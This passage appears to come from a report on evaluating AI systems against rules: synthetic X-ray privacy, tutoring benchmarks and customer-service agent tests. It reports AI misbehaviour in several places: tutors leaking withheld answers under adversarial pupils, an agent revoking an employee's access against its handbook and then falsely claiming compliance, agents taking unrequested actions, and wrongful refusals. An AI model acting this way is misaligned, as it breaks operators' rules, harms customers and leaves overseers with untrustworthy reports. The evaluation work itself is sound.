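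The researchers go further and conclude that an average synthetic picture carries a similar risk to a real X-ray, because pairs of real scans from the same patient averaged 0.59, close to Sana's 0.551. But Sana's figure averages the highest score in each group of ten, while each real pair apparently contributed a single score, so the comparison makes the synthetic scans look riskier than they are. It would also help to know how often the network gives a high score to scans from two different patients. If it does so for 10% of such pairs, much of the apparent risk comes from false matches.

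Even with those doubts, a hospital shouldn't assume that a synthetic scan is anonymous. American and European privacy law (HIPAA and the GDPR) protects patients whom someone can identify from a scan, even a synthetic one. The average re-identification risk may again hide a higher risk for the patients who matter most, since synthetic scans showing a disease had a noticeably higher risk than healthy ones. The team recommends measuring privacy separately for each disease, as it did for realism.

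## Education: tutoring rules, reading level and teaching pictures

Leaving out important information can injure a patient in healthcare, but a maths tutor should often withhold the solution, because a pupil who has read it has no reason to work it out. If a school tells a model to give only hints and the model gives the solution, it has failed to follow the control, even if the solution is correct.

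### One mistake and three replies

Suppose a pupil has to solve 2(x + 3) = 14. The pupil writes 2x + 3 = 14, then 2x = 11, then x = 5.5, having multiplied the x by 2 but not the 3. The right answer is 4. Here are three invented replies from a tutor with instructions not to give the answer:

- Full solution: "You forgot to multiply the 3 by 2. Your first line should be 2x + 6 = 14, so 2x = 8 and x = 4."
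- Encouragement: "Good try, but that isn't right. Check your working and have another go."
- Hint: "Your last two steps are fine, but look at the first. Put x = 1 into 2(x + 3) and into 2x + 3. Do you get the same number?"

| Reply | Correct | Finds the error | Guides the pupil | Withholds the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Encouragement | yes | no | no | yes |
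| Hint | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An ordinary maths test would pass only the full solution, since no other reply contains the answer. A test that checks only for leaked answers would pass the encouragement, even though it doesn't help the student. As with any other constraint, testers therefore have to measure the quality of the reply as well as whether it withholds the answer.

It can also be hard to say what counts as withholding the answer. The reply "2x = 8, so what is x?" never states it but leaves the pupil almost nothing to do. A program that searches for the number 4 would pass this reply. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, use a judge model that also fails a tutor for making the remaining work trivial, which is closer to what a teacher would want.

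### The main tutoring tests

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) measures subject knowledge and teaching separately, in seven tasks. These include solving problems, finding the first wrong step in a pupil's work and writing the tutor's next message. A small scoring model compares that message with the one a human teacher wrote, and the *win rate* is the share of these comparisons that the tested model wins. The scoring model rated an expert teacher's message above a novice's in 84% of 482 pairs.

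| Model | Problems solved | Win rate | Win rate in longer dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 63% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 46% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 64% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88% | 6% | 5% |

Qwen2.5-Math, a model trained to solve maths problems, almost always lost to the teacher. The table supports the claim that subject knowledge and teaching ability are largely separate, which is weaker than the trade-off Macina and Daheim's team describes. Llama 3.2 3B has the same win rate as LearnLM although it solves far fewer problems, and LearnLM comes first or joint first in every column. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on its own benchmark, where leading models did well on tasks with checkable answers but struggled to apply teaching principles.

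Newer models beat human teachers more often. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, which uses the same scoring model on 500 conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 75% of comparisons with human teachers and Qwen3.8-27B won 82%. Eduardo-27B, a version of Qwen that the researchers trained to tutor, won 89%. But beating a human teacher isn't always a high standard. In another set of transcripts, human tutors gave answers or solved the problem with the pupil in about 29% of their moves.

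The operator's prompt can matter as much as the model. GPT-4o's win rate on *MathTutorBench* rose from 50% to 82% when the prompt listed the desired teaching behaviours, although most other models gained much less. In simulated lessons based on real transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48 out of 1 for rigour with a plain prompt and 0.92 with one that stated the marking criteria. A school can't expect quite so large an improvement, because that prompt specified exactly what would be scored.

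*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) covers six science and maths subjects with 1,490 tasks. In each task, the model has to adapt an explanation to a confused student, give feedback on a student's work, or write a hint. More than half of the tasks include an image, such as a photograph of handwritten work. Experts wrote a rubric for each task. Meeting a critical criterion earns 5 points and meeting an ordinary one earns 1, while a serious failure, such as giving away the answer, loses 5. As in HealthBench, the score is the total divided by the points available.

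For the algebra mistake, a rubric might give 5 points for pointing to the bracket, 5 for a question that helps the pupil see the error and 1 for confirming the correct steps, and deduct 5 for giving the answer. The hint scores 11 out of 11. The full solution gets 5 for pointing to the bracket but loses 5 for giving the answer, so it scores 0. The encouragement also scores 0, so the total doesn't distinguish a reply that helps too much from one that helps too little.

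When Scale Labs' *TutorBench* came out, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.7%. Muse Spark now leads the leaderboard with 68.6%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.6%. The leaderboard includes no GPT-6 model, so the best current score may be higher. Scores are low partly because Srinivasa's team kept only tasks on which at least three of five leading models scored below 50%. In the original tests, models did worst at adapting an explanation to a student's confusion (47% on average) and better at writing hints (54%).

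Both benchmarks depend on an automatic judge of teaching, and such judges are still imperfect. Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*, report on a competition to build them. More than 50 teams took part. Their systems had to label 1,547 replies to pupils' mistakes as good, partly good or bad in four respects, and the organisers compared the labels with their own:

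| What the system had to judge | Best F1 score |
|---|---|
| Whether the reply identifies the mistake | 0.72 |
| Whether it shows where the mistake is | 0.60 |
| Whether it gives useful guidance | 0.58 |
| Whether the pupil knows what to do next | 0.71 |

The F1 scores here are averages over the three labels, so a system that always answered "good" on identifying mistakes would score only 0.28, although it would be right 74% of the time. In a separate contest to guess which of nine tutors wrote each reply, the best system scored 0.97. Recognising a tutor's style was thus much easier than judging its guidance, which is a reason to worry that a judge model will give higher scores to a familiar style.

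### Long sessions, persistent pupils and young children

A tutor may work with the same pupil for months, so some newer tests include a learning history. *RegulaTutor* (2026) describes one of them, LongTutor, which has 1,000 cases, each with 199 records of a pupil's earlier work and a new question. The model has to find the relevant evidence, judge how well the pupil knows the topic, and then teach. If it misjudges what the pupil knows, it may give good hints about the wrong thing. *OmniEdu* (2026) reports that the best model at judging pupils' knowledge chose the right one of four categories in only 54% of cases.

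*TutorCaseBench* (2026) has 923 dialogues based on published case studies of pupils with learning and behavioural difficulties. When models had to write a reply, the best of 11 satisfied a rubric criterion in 55.8% of cases. Models were better at choosing a suitable strategy from a list, so a multiple-choice test would overstate their tutoring ability.

In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) gave tutor models the solutions to 240 maths problems and told them not to reveal the answers. A simulated pupil then repeatedly pressed for the answers. The six smaller open models revealed them about 40% to 75% of the time, and the three trained specifically for tutoring did no better than the others. GPT-5 revealed answers much less often, though some of its hints gave away most of the solution.

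How often a tutor leaked the answer depended heavily on the simulated pupil. When the researchers just prompted a model to act as a pupil who wants the answer, the pupil often solved the problem itself, and one tutor, Qwen2.5-32B, leaked the answer in only 4% of conversations. When they trained a model to press for answers, the same tutor leaked in 70%. A school that tested only with the prompted pupil would think this tutor was safe. Having the tutor reason about its reply before sending it cut the 70% to 3%, so the weakness can be fixed in at least some models.

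Safety for children needs its own test. *SafeTutors* (2026) judges harm and teaching together over whole sessions in maths, physics and chemistry, because some failures appear only after several messages. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested whether answers suit children aged 7 to 11. Scores rose by 9–47% when the wording suggested that a child was asking, and by another 10–30% when the prompt stated the child's age. A primary school should therefore state the age group in the system prompt instead of relying on the model to guess it. Results also varied between languages and countries.

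### Whether following the rules helps pupils learn

A tutor could follow every rule without helping pupils learn. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how tutoring rules affect learning in a field experiment in high-school maths, published in *PNAS* in 2025. Some pupils practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a guarded version instructed to give hints instead of answers, and some without a chatbot. Both chatbots raised practice scores, and the guarded one raised them more. In a later exam without help, pupils who had used the plain chatbot did worse than those who had practised without one. The guarded version largely prevented this loss, but its users did not clearly outperform pupils without a chatbot.

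Practice scores were therefore a bad guide to learning with both chatbots. Following the tutoring rules seems to have protected pupils from harm, but it didn't measurably raise their exam scores. The experiment also can't show how much of the protection came from withholding answers, because the guarded chatbot also had teachers' solutions and notes on common mistakes, which probably made it more accurate.

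*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) summarises newer trials, which had mixed results. Kestin and colleagues found that pupils learned more from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class, and Fischer and colleagues also found a benefit. In a five-month high-school trial by Chung and colleagues, pupils did better in an unaided final exam when the system adapted the order of practice problems to them. That result is stronger evidence for choosing problems well than for good conversation. But a tutor called Ruffle&Riley made learning more engaging without a significant short-term advantage over reading, and Oreopoulos and Low found that long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, didn't necessarily lead to much real tutoring.

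These trials are exceptions. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak's team classified, 77 assessed the quality of teaching, but only 10 measured human learning, and one tested whether pupils could apply what they learned to new material or remember it later.

Simulated pupils are cheaper, but they can't fill this gap yet. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, the "pupil" is a small language model that attempts a problem before and after tutoring. The learning gain is the improvement as a share of the improvement possible:

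$$\text{gain} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

If the pupil's success rate rises from 40% to 55%, the gain is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. When the rate fell, the researchers used the difference between the two rates. To keep copying from raising the success rate, they tested the pupil on a new version of the problem and hid everything the tutor had written.

Even so, two tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, while competent tutors produced gains of 0.19 to 0.29. The researchers then trained a small tutor with and without a penalty for making false statements and giving away the solution. Without the penalty, it gave away the solution in 61% of conversations instead of 31%, but the gain barely changed (0.23 against 0.25). Much of the gain apparently came from the pupil's own attempts. A language model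 also doesn't reduce its effort when help is available, as the pupils with the plain chatbot may have done.

Withholding answers more strictly isn't always better. Pupils who get too much help don't do the thinking, and those who get too little get stuck, a problem education researchers call the *assistance dilemma*. A test that only counts leaked answers can detect too much help but not too little.

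### Matching a text to the reader

Explanations also have to suit the pupil's reading level. Schools usually state the target as a school grade or, for a foreign language, as a level of the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which runs from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced). A readability formula can estimate a text's grade. CEFR levels describe what a learner can do with the language, so checking a text against them requires a trained classifier or a teacher.

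In a 2025 study by Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan, cited by Adak and colleagues, AI Spanish tutors drifted from the requested CEFR language level as the conversation went on. Testers should therefore check the last replies in a lesson as well as the first.

Readability formulas have a more basic limit, which two sentences show:

- Plants use light to make sugar from air and water.
- Plants use light to make sugar from soil and water.

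Each sentence has ten words and twelve syllables, so each gets a Flesch–Kincaid grade of about 2.5. But the sentence about soil is false and repeats a mistake many children already make. The formula also doesn't measure whether a pupil knows a word. The chemistry term "mole", for example, is short but hard to understand.

Checking that keywords are still present doesn't solve this. If "air" is one of five keywords and a text replaces it with "soil", with nothing else missing, the text would still easily pass Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues' content check, scoring 0.96 out of 1.

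A better check is to write questions that the original text answers, such as "What do plants make sugar from?", and see whether the simplified text gives the same answers. A judge model can do this for thousands of texts. Some pupils should answer the questions too, since a text can keep every fact and still be too hard for them. Accuracy and reading level therefore need separate scores. Many of the health texts in Amin and colleagues' study, for example, were accurate but too hard to read.

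### Pictures for science lessons

A labelled diagram can teach something false even if every object in it looks right. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) tests image models on 1,300 natural-science illustrations from research journals. Experts wrote a prompt for each one. A vision-language model then listed the small elements in each illustration (objects, labels, relations and layout), and experts corrected the list.

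The benchmark has three measures. *Instruction faithfulness* is how much of the content in the prompt the picture shows correctly. *Reasoning enrichment* is how much it adds of the useful detail that was in the original illustration but not in the prompt. *Semantic precision* is the share of the picture's content that the prompt or the original supports. For example, a picture with nine supported labels and three unsupported ones has a precision of 9/12 = 0.75 for labels. Here are four of the nine models:

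| Model | Faithfulness | Enrichment | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

GPT Image 2 has a serious weakness that its average faithfulness score does not show. It scored 0.89 for layout and 0.81 for objects, but only 0.57 for relations and 0.39 for labels. Labels and arrows usually convey most of what a diagram teaches, so a teacher should look at the label and relation scores first.

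The scoring rule for labels is also a poor fit for classrooms. A misspelled label scores 0. A correctly spelled one gets half a point for being readable and another half if it is attached to the right thing. In a diagram of the water cycle, "evaportion" on the correct arrow would score 0, while "evaporation" on the arrow for rain would score 0.5, even though most teachers would prefer the misspelled label.

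Precision needs similar care. Content counts as "unsupported" if it appears in neither the prompt nor the original, so an extra label would lower the picture's precision even if it were true and helpful.

Three experts rated 1,080 of the pictures, and their rankings agreed closely with those of the judge model GPT-5.4 (correlations of 0.84 to 0.89). This agreement supports the comparison between models more than the exact scores. The illustrations are complicated, with an average of 41 to 68 required elements depending on the field and format. Models would probably do better on a simple classroom diagram, but a diagram for children has to be almost free of errors because children are less likely to notice them.

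### The UK standards for schools

The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out safety standards for AI products in English schools and colleges. The department first published them in January 2025 and added standards on cognitive development in January 2026. By default, a product for learners shouldn't give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should start with hints, ask the pupil to try the problem, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt.

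The tutoring benchmarks apply a simpler rule than the standards. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) reduces the criteria of four major benchmarks to a few shared signals, and stating the answer always counts against the tutor. Under the standards, whether the tutor may state the answer depends on what has happened so far. The pupil with the algebra problem has made a genuine attempt, so a full solution could be acceptable later, but the tutor should still begin with a hint. To test this, a school or supplier needs whole conversations in which one simulated pupil asks for the answer at once, another makes a single attempt, and a third is still stuck after several hints. The correct behaviour differs in each case, and a tutor that never gives the answer would handle the third case wrongly.

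Other parts of the standards have only partial counterparts in the tests:

| What the Department expects | Closest test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering that holds throughout a conversation | *SafeTutors* | Subjects other than maths, physics and chemistry |
| Filtering that suits the user's age | Arif and colleagues | Pupils older than 11 |
| Protection against users who try to get round the rules | Zhao and colleagues | Harmful material, since the test covers only answers |
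| Reports on how often pupils hand their thinking to the product | None of these | Everything, since this is a feature of the product |

The standards also don't specify how many conversations a supplier must test or how many failures are acceptable, only that a product should "consistently perform as intended". The Department is collecting practical examples of the standards, according to the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, and these may make the requirements more concrete. Until then, a school could ask the supplier how many whole conversations it tested and what share of them broke a rule.

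The Department also expects suppliers to support their claims with robust and transparent evidence. A good benchmark score is relevant evidence that a product follows tutoring rules. If the supplier claims that pupils learn more, the school should ask for results from an exam that pupils took without the product.

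## Customer service: following company policy in conversation

On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

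The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars, or 812.02 with interest and fees. (Air Canada never explained what kind of program the chatbot was, so the case isn't evidence about language models in particular.)

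That chatbot made a false statement about policy. A system that can also issue refunds might take a *forbidden action*, such as paying a refund that the policy rules out. The best-known tests of customer-service agents are much better at catching forbidden actions, which show up in the company's database, than false statements, which exist only in the conversation.

### How τ-bench marks a refund request

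τ-bench, from 2024, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each one works like this:

1. The agent gets a written policy and a set of tools. Some tools look things up in a database, and others change it, for example by cancelling a reservation.
2. A second model plays the customer, with private instructions about what to ask for.
3. The two exchange messages until the conversation ends, and the agent uses its tools along the way.
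4. A program compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts that the task required, such as a price.

The agent passes only if the database matches and the required facts are there.

Suppose an airline refunds a ticket only if the customer cancels within 24 hours of booking or has insurance. A customer who booked three days ago without insurance wants the money back. When the agent refuses, the customer claims that someone on the phone promised an exception, and then threatens to complain. The right outcome is an unchanged database. Here are five invented agents:

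| What the agent does | Final database | τ-bench's verdict | Acceptable to the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the booking, explains the rule and keeps refusing | unchanged | pass | yes |
| Gives in and pays the refund | changed | fail | no |
| Refuses, but adds that the customer can claim after the trip | unchanged | pass | no |
| Refuses without looking up the booking | unchanged | pass | no |
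| Never replies | unchanged | pass | no |

The third agent makes Air Canada's mistake. The fourth happens to be right about this customer but would also turn away one with insurance.

The case in the last row has occurred in practice. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty-response agent passed only 6% of the retail tasks, where the customer is usually entitled to something.

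An easy remedy is to report separate scores for tasks that require a change to the database and tasks that don't. The silent agent would then score 0% on the tasks that require a change. The problem remains in later versions. *Veritas* (2026), a system for building checkers, set aside some tasks from τ-bench's successor because the checker couldn't distinguish a correct run from doing nothing.

### Customers who act, speak and need documents

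*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers must do some of the work themselves. The simulated customer has a mock phone with 30 tools, such as one that switches airplane mode on or off. The agent can't operate the phone, so it has to talk the customer through the repair. A program starts each task by breaking something, for instance by turning on airplane mode, and at the end checks whether the service works, so an agent that does nothing fails.

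Agents found it harder to guide a customer through a repair than to do the repair themselves. When the agent controlled all the tools, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points higher and o4-mini's was 25 points higher. Agents also did worse when the simulated customer was a retired librarian who was nervous about technology than when it was an office worker who used a phone every day. If most of a company's customers are like the librarian, it should test its agent with simulated customers like her.

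Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, released another version in March 2026. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* adds a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents, and live voice calls. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, describe the bank tasks, where an agent has to find the right policy before it can apply it. One task may need a card dispute and a higher credit limit, handled in the right order, followed by a refusal when the customer claims something that contradicts the policy. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* gives later results for the same tasks. Here they are beside some older scores:

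| Test | Agent | Success on one attempt | Success on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61% | about 25% (8 attempts) |
| Airline, 2024 | GPT-4o | 35% | – |
| Telecom, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | – |
| Bank, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (4 attempts) |
| Bank, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 attempts) |

Leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the retail, airline and telecom tasks on one attempt. The banking tasks remained hard for GPT-5.5, though the GPT-6 models may well do better.

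GPT-5.5 scores 20.6% in the last column (pass^k). It would score only 2% if it had the same 37.4% chance of passing every bank task, so its failures cluster on certain tasks.

Finding the right document is only part of the difficulty. When the March testers gave agents the documents they needed, the best success rate rose to only about 40%. Some models also took the right actions and then added one nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card.

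*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents with a simulated caller who has an accent, interrupts and calls with noise in the background. When the benchmark launched, voice agents passed 31–51% of tasks with clean audio and 26–38% under realistic conditions. Text models passed about 54% without reasoning first and about 85% with it. The most common problem was the identity check, because an agent that mishears one letter of a name or email address can't open the account. By May 2026, voice agents had closed most of the gap with text models that don't reason.

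### Simulated customers and real ones

The simulated customer can also make mistakes, which can raise or lower the agent's score. Barres and colleagues had annotators read 200 conversations, and they found customer errors in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the retail ones and 16% of the telecom ones, where the mock phone limits what the customer can do. Errors made the task impossible in 13% of airline, 12% of retail and 6% of telecom conversations. At those rates, even a perfect agent would score about 87% on the airline tasks.

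Errors by the simulated customer can also help the agent. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept the same GPT-5.5 agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796, enough to reorder many leaderboards. In 24.4% of the agent's successes, the customer had failed a separate check on how faithfully it played its part. In one telecom conversation, the customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never did, and the agent still passed.

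In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with people. They first ran a GPT-4o agent five times on each retail task with a simulated customer, then picked 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. This set the agent's average success rate with the simulated customer at 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%, which looks like a good match.

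The match is much worse for individual levels of difficulty, where the gap averaged 15 points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed all five times, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed three times out of five. Luck probably explains some of the first gap, since a task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time. Luck explains the second gap less well, because the success rate on a rerun should have risen from 60% towards the agent's average for all retail tasks, about 68%. Neither figure is precise, though, because each level had only three tasks.

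An airline that tests its agent only with a simulated customer would also miss a difference between groups of people. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of requests from speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% from speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues allowed for age, education and experience with AI.

Simulated customers also tend to be too polite and cooperative, which *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls "benevolence bias". This is a particular problem for refund tasks like the one above, because a customer who accepts the first refusal doesn't test whether the agent can stick to it.

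### Wrong answer keys and unclear policies

Many of the original airline tasks had faulty answers. Princeton's leaderboard page for them, titled *Benchmark*, reports known problems in 24 of the 50. Some answer keys required a cancellation that the policy forbids, or listed the wrong passenger details. These faulty tasks made the agents look much less capable than they were. The best score was 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 sound ones, which have their own *Benchmark* page.

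Unclear policies are harder to correct than wrong answers. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, looked for airline rules with more than one defensible reading. In one case, the policy forbids changing a basic economy flight but lets every customer upgrade to a better cabin. It doesn't settle whether a customer may upgrade and then change the flight. Gaps like this affected seven of the 50 tasks. Cao ran three models four times on each task:

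| Model | 7 ambiguous tasks | Other 43 tasks | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% | 47.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 35.7% | 40.7% | 40.0% |

Leaving out the ambiguous tasks widens GPT-5's lead over Kimi from 12.5 to 16.2 points but doesn't change the models' ranking. On the ambiguous tasks alone, GPT-5 comes last. Cao takes this as a sign that those tasks measure whether a model's interpretation happens to match the answer key. This is plausible, but seven tasks are too few to be sure.

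Sierra's March 2026 release corrected 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven of these, partly thanks to audits by Amazon and suggestions from Anthropic. But the corrections changed the answers or the customer's instructions and left the policy as it was. In the new answer key, the answer to the upgrade question is yes in one task and no in another. One more sentence in the policy would have settled both tasks and any future task that raises the question.

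*SABER* (2025) also produced a corrected version of τ-bench, which again showed differences between strong models that the faulty tasks had obscured. In the evidence so far, corrections raise scores and widen the gaps between models more than they change the rankings, but Cao's is the only comparison here with named models on both the original and corrected tasks. *TAU-bench Airline*, another Princeton leaderboard, withdrew one group of results in December 2025 because the worked examples in the agent's prompt included tasks from the test.

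A company that writes its own test will probably find the same gaps in its policy, since it wrote the policy for staff who can ask a manager. It should look for them before writing the answer key. Cao found two ambiguous rules in the retail tasks, but they did no damage because the tools refused any second change to an order. The airline's cancellation tool makes no such check, so preventing an improper cancellation depends on the agent.

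### Breaches that leave no trace

An agent can leave the database in the correct state even if it breaks company policy along the way. *PolicyGuide* (2026) examined passing runs and counted the changes an agent made without a required lookup, such as checking a booking before cancelling it. A plain agent skipped a required lookup for 25.4% of the changes in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks. Those changes were correct by luck or because the customer had told the truth.

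Companies often use a judge model to review live service conversations because there is no answer key to check them against. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested how well this works on 2,160 airline and retail conversations. When the judge assessed the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the database check only 56.2% of the time. Two annotators then labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The judge passed at least ten of them. In one, the agent wrongly cancelled a reservation, and the judge missed the error because the conversation ended pleasantly.

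A stronger judge still passed six of the 11 incorrect conversations. With the policy document in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct ones. A simple rule did better. It compared whether the task called for a change with whether one happened, and caught all 11 without using a model. But the rule requires advance knowledge of whether a change is due, which a live service usually lacks, and it would pass a refund of the wrong amount.

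Neither the rule nor the database check would catch the Air Canada reply. Several newer benchmarks score what happens in the conversation as well:

- *CXBench* (2026) checks whether the agent made the required disclosures and kept within limits on what it may promise.
- *Beyond IVR* (2026) scores whether the agent followed the prescribed steps in order, for example a risk assessment before a loan decision.
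- *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) looks for forbidden actions, unwanted changes to other records, and private details given out before an identity check.

The limits on promises most closely resemble Moffatt's case. An airline could add a direct test by having customers ask about each rule in several ways, including after they have travelled, and comparing every answer with the policy.

### When the customer contradicts the operator

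The operator usually puts its rules in the system prompt, before the customer's messages. If the two conflict, the model is supposed to follow the operator. IHEval, which Zhihan Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, tests this with 3,538 examples in nine tasks. It ranks the system prompt first, then the user's message, then earlier conversation, then tool output. Each task has versions where the instructions agree and versions where they conflict, for instance when the system prompt sets one format and the user demands another.

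The drop between the two versions is the useful measure, because a model that can't produce the format at all would fail both. Every model Zhang and colleagues tested did much worse when instructions conflicted, and the best open model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. Those models are now old. The newer system-prompt tasks in AdvancedIF measure whether models follow an operator's instructions, but they don't isolate conflicts this way.

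*HANDBOOK.md* (2026) suggests that the problem persists in a subtler form. It gives agents a long company handbook and then places an official-sounding instruction in their working environment. In one task, the instruction was to process an employee's departure, and the agent should have held off and referred it to someone. In every trial the researchers examined, GPT-5.5 looked up all the facts it needed to make the right decision, but then filed the ticket, revoked the employee's access and announced the departure.

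In nearly all the failed runs, the agent ended by confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. Testers should therefore never accept the agent's own account as evidence. *HANDBOOK.md* recommends enforcing hard rules outside the model, as the retail tools do.

Not every customer request conflicts with company policy. The policy may let the customer choose the language, the level of detail or the order in which the agent handles two problems. A good test includes such requests too, because otherwise a model could do well by ignoring the customer.

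### Wrongful refusals

An agent that refuses everyone never breaks a prohibition. To catch it, a test needs customers who are entitled to what they ask for, and two separate rates:

$$\text{breach rate} = \frac{\text{forbidden requests granted}}{\text{forbidden requests}} \qquad \text{wrongful refusal rate} = \frac{\text{permitted requests refused}}{\text{permitted requests}}$$

Pairs of nearly identical cases work best, as in ComplexBench's stricter test of conditional instructions. For example, one customer booked three days ago without insurance, and a second differs only in having it. Both press the agent equally hard, and the agent gets credit only if it refuses the first and pays the second.

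Tests should report the rate of transfers to staff separately, because an agent that transfers every customer never breaches policy or wrongly refuses a request. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) counts a transfer as correct in some cases and wrong in others. Of its 132 policy cases, 71 require the agent to approve or refuse by rule and 34 require it to escalate. In another 12 the customer misremembers a fact, in ten the agent must check the customer's identity first, and in five the right action depends on whether the customer keeps pushing.

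Safeguards can cause wrongful refusals. Im added checks that reviewed the evidence before the agent could change anything. The checks did not significantly reduce forbidden changes, which occurred in 11.1% of conversations without them, but they did reject valid requests. The summary they relied on had left out the order's status and the fact that the customer had already proved their identity.

Confidentiality involves the same trade-off. CRMArena-Pro, published in 2025 by Kung-Hsiang Huang and colleagues at Salesforce, tests agents on 19 kinds of sales and service task. Some requests are for information the agent shouldn't reveal, such as another customer's data. Leading agents of the time completed about 58% of ordinary tasks in a single exchange and 35% over several, but they hardly ever recognised confidential information on their own. Prompting them to protect it helped, but often made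 them worse at ordinary tasks. The test's design is still worth copying, although the figures are dated.

### Results from live service

Companies can observe few of these measures once a system is live. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian bank, tests new versions of its agents on simulated customers and then tracks business results. The two main results are the self-service rate, roughly the share of customers who manage without staff, and a rating of how likely customers are to recommend the bank. Nubank also compares its simulated conversations with real ones, which addresses the weakness Seshadri and colleagues found.

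Both results can look good at first even when the chatbot's answer is wrong. Moffatt got a clear and welcome reply from the chatbot and booked a flight the same day, so the conversation would have counted as a self-service success and might have earned a good rating. Almost three months later, after a string of emails, Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". To catch such errors, a company has to trace complaints and refund disputes back to the conversations that caused them, and check a random sample of apparently successful conversations against its policy.
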